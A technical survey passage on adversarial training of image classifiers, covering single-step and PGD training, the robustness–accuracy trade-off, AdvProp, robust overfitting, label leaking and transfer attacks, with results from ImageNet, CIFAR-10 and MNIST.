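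The effect is different if the attacker can reduce the margin below zero. An example with margin 0.2 is classified correctly when clean but incorrectly under attack, with a worst-case loss of 0.77. Multiplying the weights by ten raises that loss to 1.70, so reducing the loss on this example favours smaller weights and less confident predictions. When many examples are like this, the model is underfitting, meaning it cannot fit even its training data well. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training then makes the underfitting worse.

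Adversarial training of maxout networks worked well on MNIST at ε = 0.25. With L1 weight decay on the first layer, a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at more than 5% training error, and smaller coefficients gave no regularisation benefit. In a deep network, L1 weight decay greatly overestimates the damage an attacker can do, because no single perturbation can be the worst case for all the weights at once.

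### Lower clean accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

On ImageNet, adversarial training slightly reduced clean accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues, who used single-step attacks, saw it fall from 78.4% to 77.6%, and from 78.7% to 78.1% in a deeper network. The loss depended on how many of the 32 images in each batch they altered. Clean accuracy was 78.2% with none altered, 78.3% with four, 77.6% with 16 and 76.3% with all 32.

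They suggest that adversarial training is a regulariser on both MNIST and ImageNet, but that networks need one more on MNIST. Test error is the training error plus the gap between training and test error. A regulariser narrows the gap but usually raises the training error. On MNIST, a large network has almost no training error, so most of its test error comes from the gap and a regulariser helps. On ImageNet, the best networks of 2016 still made many mistakes on their training images, and a regulariser could raise the training error by more than it narrowed the gap.

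Kurakin and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation and do not test it directly. The deeper network's smaller loss of accuracy fits it, since a larger network underfits less, but the two networks' losses differ by just 0.2 points. The other regularisers still helped alongside adversarial training, as clean accuracy fell by another 0.1 to 0.5 points when they removed dropout, label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) or both.

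Training against PGD has a much larger effect on clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues report that their wide CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, so it made over two and a half times as many mistakes on clean images. Their MNIST network fell from 99.2% to 98.8%, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues, who used a weaker attack and included clean images in the training loss, had seen accuracy improve on the same dataset.

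Networks of this kind can usually fit the clean CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, so ordinary underfitting can't explain the fall. But classifying a whole ball of images around each training image is harder, and a network with ample capacity for the clean task can still underfit this one. In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, some small networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training but predicted the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

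### Whether robustness must reduce accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured clean accuracy at several training budgets. They trained against PGD, first on altered images only and then on batches that were half clean.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ training budget | Clean accuracy, altered images only | Clean accuracy, half clean |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 | 99.31% | – |
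| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.36% | 99.43% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.99% | 99.22% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.37% | 99.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 92.20% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 89.64% | 90.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 86.54% | 88.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.57% | 84.72% |

A small budget did not reduce clean accuracy on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 even 2/255 reduced it by two to three points, and the reduction grew with the budget. Including clean images in training recovered about five points of clean accuracy at 8/255 but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%. The reduction in clean accuracy also depends on network size. At 8/255, this narrow network lost 12.6 points when trained only on altered images, while Mądry and colleagues' network, which has the same design but layers ten times as wide, lost 7.9.

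Tsipras and colleagues also varied the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With more images the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than the ordinary ones. Kurakin and colleagues would expect a regulariser to help when there are few images, but the lower accuracy with many images suggests that more data would not remove the loss.

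Tsipras and colleagues showed that such a loss can be unavoidable by constructing a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 900, each equal to 0.1y plus random noise with standard deviation 1. A single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels.

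An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. Their average then has mean −0.1y and has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack, while one that uses only the average has nearly perfect accuracy on clean inputs but almost none under attack.

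Combining the features does not solve the problem. On clean data, the strong feature disagrees with the weak ones in 5% of examples, and the weak ones are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of these examples wrong, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of them. Under attack, the features disagree in 95% of examples, and the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these examples from the clean ones where the features disagree, so it still follows the weak features at least four fifths of the time and is wrong. In the remaining 5%, all the features point to the wrong class. Robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

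The general theorem limits the robust accuracy of a classifier with clean error e to e·p/(1−p), where p is the reliability of the strong feature. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. This limit holds for any amount of training data.

The theorem applies to photographs only if they resemble this artificial problem. People seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly, which suggests that a classifier could too. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, current networks may still get some of their accuracy from fragile patterns, and would lose that accuracy if training stopped them from using those patterns. The theorem proves that a trade-off can be inherent in the data, but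 how much accuracy is lost on CIFAR-10 also depends on the network and the training method.

Work from 2026 still treats the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy as unsolved. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes it, much as Tsipras and colleagues did, to features that help on clean images but change under small perturbations. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and still found a substantial loss of clean accuracy, so the gap isn't only due to robust networks using older designs.

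TRADES makes the balance between the two goals explicit. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives its loss as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

Here p_θ(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second is a regulariser that penalises any change in the probabilities under attack, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger β puts more weight on robustness, and its usual value for CIFAR-10 is 6.

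Training on more clean images has less predictable results. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tests networks trained with a mixture of budgets, including zero. Doubling the weight on clean images raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.08% to 92.77% in a small network and from 94.19% to 94.56% in a larger one. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.45% to 44.85% in the small network but fell from 48.27% to 46.63% in the larger one.

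### Separate normalisation for altered images

In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by training with adversarial examples. They attributed earlier drops in accuracy partly to batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance. During training it computes these statistics from the current batch, and at test time it uses averages stored during training. If a batch mixes clean and adversarial images, as Kurakin and colleagues had recommended, the statistics fit neither kind well.

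The method of Xie and colleagues, AdvProp, gives the network a second set of normalisation layers:

1. Attack a clean batch while the network uses the second set.
2. Compute the loss on the clean batch with the main set and on the altered batch with the second set.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights, which both kinds of image share apart from the normalisation layers.

At test time the network uses only the main set. In training, the second set adds about 0.5% to the parameter count of EfficientNet-B7, a large image network.

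Xie and colleagues compared three ways of training ResNets, a common family of image networks, on ImageNet. Two of the methods were adversarial, and both used clean and altered images. The attack was PGD with five steps and a budget of 4 pixel levels.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
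| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

Separate normalisation turned a loss of 1.4 to 3.2 points into a gain of 0.4 to 0.8, which is strong evidence that mixed statistics caused much of the loss in these networks. Mixed statistics can't be the only factor, because EfficientNet-B7 improved from 84.5% to 85.1% even with shared normalisation, and to 85.2% with AdvProp. Xie and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at handling both kinds of image, and that their budget of 4 was easier to learn from than the budgets of up to 16 in earlier work. They do not explain why large ResNets did not benefit in the same way.

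Larger EfficientNets gained more from AdvProp. The gain was at most 0.4 points for networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 and at least 0.6 points for larger ones. The smallest network, EfficientNet-B0, did best with a perturbation budget of one pixel level, while EfficientNet-B7 did better with stronger attacks. These results fit the view that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, since larger networks have more spare capacity and a greater tendency to overfit.

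AdvProp helped more on unusual images. EfficientNet-B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images with altered textures. Xie and colleagues designed AdvProp to improve recognition, and these tests don't measure resistance to attacks.

The method also takes far more computation than ordinary training. With a five-step attack, each batch needs seven forward-backward passes, five for the attack and one each for the clean and altered images. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that accuracy dropped sharply, to 66.8%, when training was stopped after 15 epochs to stay within the computation used by ordinary training, and it proposes a version that needs less computation.

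### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can itself overfit. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through training and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training images. They called this robust overfitting. The table gives their results under PGD, with a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other datasets. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

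| Dataset | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, best | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

"Best" means the point in training with the highest robust accuracy. On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell by about seven or eight points, so someone watching only clean accuracy would keep training too long. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a milder version of this on MNIST, where clean validation error was flat while adversarial validation error still changed, and they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop. The ImageNet figures come from extra training of an existing network and vary a lot from epoch to epoch.

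On CIFAR-10 the peak came shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. Lowering the learning rate more gradually did not prevent the later fall and gave a lower peak. Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network adapts to a weak training attack and fails against stronger ones even on training images.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the network that did best. This gave a small CIFAR-10 network 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% they got by choosing the network on the test set itself. None of the usual regularisers did better on its own. At the end of training, the best setting of L1 weight decay gave 47.0%, ordinary (squared) weight decay 44.8%, and cutout, which hides a random patch of each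 image, 51.2%.

Early stopping also explained much of the apparent progress since PGD training. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large improvement. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from plain PGD training with early stopping, using the same architecture and a 20-step attack. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

Extra data was the only addition that clearly helped. With early stopping and 500,000 more images labelled by an ordinary classifier, the small network reached 59.8%. Larger networks were more robust at both the peak and the end of training, but their robustness still fell between the two, whereas test accuracy in ordinary training usually keeps improving.

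In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose that networks become less robust on new images late in training because they rely less on features shared between classes, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network rule out the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. Early in training, the benefit is larger. Later, when the training loss is already low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features found only in cars, along with memorised details of the training images. This leaves it with less evidence for classifying new images under attack.

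To test this, Wei and colleagues measured how much each feature in the last layer contributed to each class score on attacked test images, and how similar these contributions were between classes. The similarity rose until the network reached its best robust accuracy, at epoch 108 of 200, and was lower by the end of training. Robust overfitting was also mild at a training budget of 2/255 and worse at larger budgets up to 8/255, where the theory predicts that networks drop more shared features. A proof for a simplified data model supports these correlations, but they do not rule out other causes.

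The theory would also explain why softened labels help. If the label for a picture of a car gives "truck" a small probability, training penalises the network less for using wheels. Wei and colleagues cite an earlier result in which softened labels produced by another network raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%.

Researchers have not settled on one explanation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure of adversarial training. It lists memorised training examples and a loss that changes sharply with the weights as likely causes, and says early stopping and averaging the weights over training only partly solve the problem. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites theoretical results showing that robust learning can need far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple problems.

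## Single-step training on ImageNet and its results under iterative attacks

Before 2016, researchers had tested adversarial training as a defence only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, using single-step attacks.

### The training procedure

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image network with about 24 million parameters, on 50 machines. Each machine processed a batch of 32 images, and every weight update combined the results from all the machines, so one iteration covered 1,600 images. They stopped when accuracy had levelled off, after about 150,000 iterations, or nearly 190 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images.

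For the first 10,000 iterations they used only clean images, which let them start many experiments from the same partly trained network. After that, each machine did the following in every iteration:

1. Read 32 labelled images.
2. For 16 of them, draw a budget ε at random between 0 and 16 pixel levels, because networks trained at one fixed ε had become robust only at that ε.
3. Compute a single-step least-likely-class ("step l.l.") example from each of the 16, using the network's current weights.
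4. Put the altered images in place of the 16 originals and leave the other 16 images clean.
5. Compute the loss on all 32 with their original labels, and update the weights.

The loss has separate controls for the number of altered images and for their weight:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{clean}} L(\theta,x_i,y_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i\in\text{altered}} L(\theta,x_i^{adv},y_i)\Big)$$

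Here m is the batch size, 32, and k is the number of altered images, 16. The weight of an altered image relative to a clean one is λ = 0.3, so the altered half of the batch gets 4.8/20.8, or 23%, of the total weight. Goodfellow and colleagues gave altered images 50% of the weight on MNIST.

Altering more of the 32 images in each batch improved accuracy on adversarial examples, but the gain was small beyond half the batch. At ε = 16, accuracy on step l.l. examples was 65.8% with four altered images, 75.4% with 16 and 75.8% with all 32. Clean accuracy kept falling as more images were altered. Starting the adversarial phase later than iteration 10,000 hardly changed clean accuracy but lowered accuracy against large perturbations by up to four percentage points.

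Kurakin and colleagues found it important to put clean and altered images in the same batch. They don't say why, but the likely reason is that batch normalisation uses each batch's own statistics during training but stored averages at test time. Suppose some value inside the network averages 0 on clean images and 2 on altered ones. If every batch held only one kind of image, normalisation would shift both averages to 0 during training. At test time it would subtract the stored average, 1, leaving clean values centred on −1 and altered values centred on +1, although the network was trained on values centred on 0. In a mixed batch the average is already about 1, so normalisation subtracts about the same amount during training and at test time.

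### Results against single-step attacks

The table gives top-1 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct only if the true class has the highest score. The test attack was step l.l., the same as in training. The deeper network is Inception v3 with two extra blocks of layers.

| Network and training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
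| Inception v3, adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Deeper network, ordinary | 78.7% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 31.6% |
| Deeper network, adversarial | 78.1% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised Inception v3's accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, within four points of its clean accuracy. Top-5 accuracy, which only requires the true class to be among the five highest-scoring classes, rose from 57.2% to 91.4%. Training on any one type of single-step example also made the network more robust to all the other types, though not equally.

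The measured accuracy of the adversarially trained Inception v3 rose from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 2 is also allowed at ε = 8. The single-step attack must therefore have missed some harmful perturbations at the larger budget, though we can't tell how many from this comparison alone.

### Label leaking

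The warning sign was much clearer when Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, because the network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones.

| Attack in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step l.l. | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |

At ε = 8, the attack lowered the FGSM-trained network's error rate from 23.4% to 11.3%. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example built with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example built without it.

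They believe that the network learns to recognise the perturbation, because FGSM changes images in such a simple and predictable way. The formula for the gradient shows how the label gets into the image. If z_k is the network's score for class k and p_k its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k \;-\; \nabla_x z_y$$

The true label y appears only in the last term, but that term differs for each class, and so does the pattern of signs that FGSM adds to the image. During training, the network can lower its loss by associating each pattern with the class that produced it. An attacker would not normally want to add such a helpful pattern or know how to do so.

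Step l.l. avoids label leaking because it doesn't use the true label. Iterative attacks that use the true label didn't leak it either, presumably because their perturbations vary more and are harder to recognise.

In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), He, Li and colleagues tested directly whether the perturbation carries the label. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until it lost its resistance to iterative attacks. They gave each image a random label, computed an FGSM example from that label, and checked whether the network predicted it. A normal network's prediction should match the random label less than 10% of the time, since FGSM pushes the image away from the label it is given. The match rate rose to over 90% in a network trained at 16/255, and to about 40% at 8/255.

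One of their 8/255 networks had 75.9% clean accuracy, 99.3% accuracy under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD. When He and colleagues removed a single channel from its first layer, FGSM accuracy dropped to 13.0%, while clean accuracy changed by only 0.4 points. Most of the apparent robustness thus depended on one channel that responded to the perturbation. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares the perturbations to the triggers in a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a network to give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern appears.

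Label leaking had gone unnoticed on MNIST because the effect was small there. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network and found at most 79 leaked labels among the 10,000 test images, at ε = 0.3. Perturbations still caused more errors than they prevented, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy.

#### Choosing an attack that doesn't leak

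Kurakin and colleagues recommend against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness. An evaluator can instead use the label the network predicts, or choose the perturbation that most changes the network's full set of class probabilities. For training, Kurakin and colleagues recommend attacks that aim for a target class, either a random one or the least likely one. They compared several training attacks after 90,000 iterations and tested each network below with true-label FGSM.

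| Training attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Single step, random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Single step, least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

Training on FGSM with the predicted label gained only about three points. This is surprising, because the predicted label is the true one for most images, and the paper does not explain it. Training on either of the two target-class attacks gave almost the same results and kept more clean accuracy than training on true-label FGSM.

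*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) disagrees with the recommendation and uses true-label FGSM for training, arguing that training needs a strong attack. In its experiments, FGSM reduced accuracy more than either target-class attack, both on an ordinary network and on networks trained with each of the three attacks. The ImageNet results don't fit that ranking. At ε = 16, an ordinary Inception v3 had 36.7% accuracy under FGSM and another had 29.5% under step l.l., although the two networks had trained for different numbers of iterations.

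However, leaving the true label out of training doesn't entirely prevent label leaking. In the table above, the network trained with random target classes was slightly more accurate under FGSM at ε = 8 than on clean images. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, found a clearer case on CIFAR-10. A 110-layer network they trained by the same method with step l.l. examples had an accuracy of 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under true-label FGSM at ε = 16.

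They attribute this to how the gradient changes along the path of the attack. FGSM works well only if the gradient keeps pointing in a similar direction along that path. Na and colleagues measured the correlation between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at the FGSM image made from it, averaged over 128 test images. In a 20-layer network trained on step l.l. examples, the correlation fell quickly as ε grew and was slightly negative between about 1 and 3 pixel levels. Where the correlation is negative, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, so a larger perturbation does less harm.

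Na and colleagues also found that the gradients at the step l.l. and FGSM versions of an image stayed similar. This would explain why training on one attack affects the other, and why they regard label leaking as a natural result of single-step training, with or without true labels. The negative correlation they measured was slight and varied a lot between images, so it is weak evidence for the whole effect. Accuracy under attack can exceed clean accuracy only if the loss on many images falls below its clean value, and a brief negative correlation doesn't guarantee that.

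### Results against iterative attacks

Kurakin and colleagues then attacked the network trained on step l.l. examples with the basic iterative method and with its least-likely-class version ("iter. l.l.").

| Attack and training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iter. l.l., ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iter. l.l., adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
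| Basic iterative, ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative, adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The iterative least-likely-class attack removed nearly all of the benefit of adversarial training. At ε = 2, the attack takes only two or three steps, but it reduced accuracy to 29.1%, compared with 73.5% for a single-step attack with the same budget and the same kind of target. With five steps at ε = 4, accuracy was 7.5%. Adversarial training still raised accuracy under the iterative attack by about six percentage points at ε = 2, but by less than one at ε = 16.

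Under the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one at every budget, by 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points. The test set had 50,000 images, so the choice of images can't explain this gap, but differences between training runs could explain part of it. Another Inception v3 trained the same way scored 21.0% at ε = 16, about two points below the one in the table.

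At ε = 16, the other iterative attack shows that at least 98.5% of the test images are either already misclassified or have a harmful perturbation within the budget. Accuracy is higher under the basic method because it fails to find many of these perturbations, as it also does on the ordinary network. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the network resists the basic method in any useful sense.

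Na and colleagues saw the same failure on CIFAR-10. Their 110-layer network scored 95.2% under FGSM at ε = 16 but 9.2% under the basic iterative method at only ε = 4. On MNIST, single-step training protected much better against iterative attacks, so testing on that dataset alone could easily hide how badly the method fails on photographs. A 20-layer network trained on step l.l. examples kept 89.0% accuracy under iter. l.l. and 60.2% under the basic iterative method at ε = 0.3, where an ordinary network scored zero against both.

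Changing the activation function, the nonlinear function applied to each unit's output, gave some protection at small budgets. Kurakin and colleagues replaced the usual ReLU, r(x) = max(x, 0), with r(x)/(1 + βr(x)²), which falls back towards zero for large inputs. With β = 0.1, accuracy under iter. l.l. rose from 8.0% to 25.8% at ε = 4, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at ε = 16. The change lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points and accuracy under the single-step attack at ε = 16 by about ten, and it made the network more vulnerable to the basic iterative method. Kurakin and colleagues suggest such functions as an additional defence, but these results give little reason to rely on one.

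### Training on iterative examples and the size of the network

Kurakin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, did not make the network robust, and significantly reduced its accuracy on clean images. They give no figures for these attempts, but suggest that resisting such a wide range of perturbations may require much larger networks.

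Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did have evidence that a network's size affects its robustness. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolutional layer of Inception v3 by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and trained each version both with and without step l.l. examples. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, because each filter also receives twice as many inputs. Larger networks are also more accurate on clean images, so they measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, where a ratio of 1 means that the attack does not reduce accuracy.

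Without adversarial training, networks of a middle size were the most robust. With it, the ratio kept rising with size and came close to 1 against single-step attacks in the networks with twice the filters. Larger networks were usually more robust to iterative attacks too, but no network's ratio came near 1 against them. The iterative results are better evidence that size helps, because the single-step figures are so misleading for the standard-sized network.

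Training on iterative examples did work on ImageNet within three years. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152, which has about 60 million parameters, against PGD at a budget of 16 pixel levels. They tested it with 2,000 PGD steps towards a random wrong class. ResNet-152 is two and a half times the size of Inception v3, but size was not the only difference, and their experiments suggest another likely cause of the earlier failure.

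| PGD steps in training | Altered images only | Clean and altered, shared normalisation | Clean and altered, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.9% | about 0% | 31.2% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 38.3% |

Kurakin and colleagues had recommended normalising clean and altered images together, but five-step training done this way gave no robustness. Removing the clean images, or normalising them separately as in AdvProp, gave more than 30% accuracy with the same attack. Xie and Yuille attribute the difference to mixed batch statistics. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise finds that means and variances differ clearly between networks trained only on clean ImageNet images and those trained only on altered ones.

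Shared normalisation probably contributed to the failure in 2016, when training attacks had at most about 20 steps. It isn't an obstacle at every budget, because Xie and Yuille found that batches mixing clean and adversarial images worked well at a budget of 8, where the two kinds of image presumably differ less. Kurakin and colleagues drew budgets from the whole range up to 16, so only some of their training images had budgets in the harmful range.

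Increasing the number of layers from 152 to 338 also raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points, and it was still rising at 638 layers. In ordinary training, the same increase from 152 to 338 layers raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points. Adversarial training still took a lot of computation and lowered clean accuracy. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that training ResNet-152 against 30-step PGD took 52 hours on 128 graphics processors, or about 6,700 processor-hours. The ResNet-152 that Xie and Yuille trained only on altered images had 62.3% clean accuracy, compared with 78.9% with ordinary training.

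Later networks reach much higher robust accuracy, mostly at a smaller budget of 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet networks trained with only three PGD steps. The smallest, a ResNet-101 with 44.5 million parameters, has 71.0% clean accuracy and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The most robust, Swin-L, has 196.5 million parameters, 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack. Swin-L also had a longer training schedule and stronger data augmentation, so size explains only part of the difference.

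These percentages are not comparable with those of Xie and Yuille. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) points out that untargeted attacks, the usual kind at 4/255, are harder to defend against than Xie and Yuille's random-target attack. Even so, a network less than twice the size of Inception v3 can gain substantial robustness at 4/255, so the guess that much larger networks were needed was too pessimistic for small budgets. The 30 robust ImageNet networks that Bunzel examined average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy at this budget. Their clean accuracy is still on average 8.5 points below that of ordinarily trained networks with the same architecture.

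### Transfer between networks

Kurakin and colleagues thought that a network that fails against white-box iterative attacks might still be safe from an attacker without access to its parameters. To measure how well different attacks transfer, they used four ordinarily trained networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different random starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4. They computed adversarial examples on each network from 1,000 images at ε = 16. They kept the examples that changed that network's correct answer to a wrong one, and measured what share of them the other networks also misclassified.

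| Attack | Transfer rate | Error on the other networks, all examples kept |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iter. l.l. | 9–15% | 27–35% |

The iterative least-likely-class attack fooled its source network almost every time but had the lowest transfer rate, while FGSM was the least reliable on the source and transferred best. This is possibly because an iterative attack adapts its perturbation to the source network's particular weights, but Kurakin and colleagues did not test this explanation. Larger perturbations transferred better. Doubling ε from 8 to 16 increased the number of examples that fooled the source by less than 1%, but increased the number that also fooled a second network by more than 20%.

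The last column gives the error rates when the attacker uses every altered image without first checking it on the source network. By this measure, the basic iterative method is nearly as effective as FGSM. Iter. l.l. still does poorly, since these networks already misclassify about a fifth of clean images.

Kurakin and colleagues inferred from these results that adversarial training gives indirect protection against black-box attacks. The trained network resists single-step examples, which transfer well, and the iterative examples that still fool it transfer poorly. The transfer experiments don't establish this protection, because none of the four target networks had adversarial training.

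Na and colleagues did include such targets, using 20-layer CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 16, and found that iterative examples can transfer very well. On examples made from another ordinary network, an ordinary network's accuracy was 2.7% with the basic iterative method and 16.2% with FGSM. A network trained on step l.l. examples scored 55.8% against iterative examples from an ordinary network, but only 28.5% against those from another network trained the same way. An attacker who knows the training method could therefore train a similar network and use it to make more effective examples.

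Depth reduced this kind of transfer. With 110 layers, the adversarially trained network kept 73.2% accuracy against iterative examples from a second network trained the same way, but only 27.9% against examples from a network whose training had also included adversarial examples computed on other networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that the inference failed on ImageNet even for single-step examples, by attacking the original adversarially trained Inception v3.

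## Why single-step training leaves a network open to iterative attacks

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a network can do well in single-step training without becoming robust. The network's loss can curve so sharply near each image that a single gradient step no longer produces a harmful perturbation, although such perturbations still exist. Their measurements suggest that this happened to Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network.

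### Two solutions with the same training loss

Single-step training replaces the inner maximum with the loss at one computed point:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ L\big(\theta,\, x+\delta_\theta(x),\, y\big) \Big], \qquad \delta_\theta(x) = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The weights θ appear in both the loss and the perturbation. Changing them therefore affects both how the network classifies an altered image and which altered image the attack produces.

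If the network is flexible enough, two very different kinds of weights can bring this training loss close to zero. In the robust solution, no perturbation in the ball does any harm:

$$L\big(\theta, x+\delta_\theta(x), y\big) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y) \;\approx\; 0$$

In what Tramèr and colleagues call the degenerate solution, the FGSM image is harmless but other images in the ball are not:

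$$L\big(\theta, x+\delta_\theta(x), y\big) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

The training program computes only the left-hand side, which is small in both cases. The two cases differ in the maximum, which the program never computes. A linear classifier cannot reach the degenerate solution, because FGSM finds the exact maximum for it.

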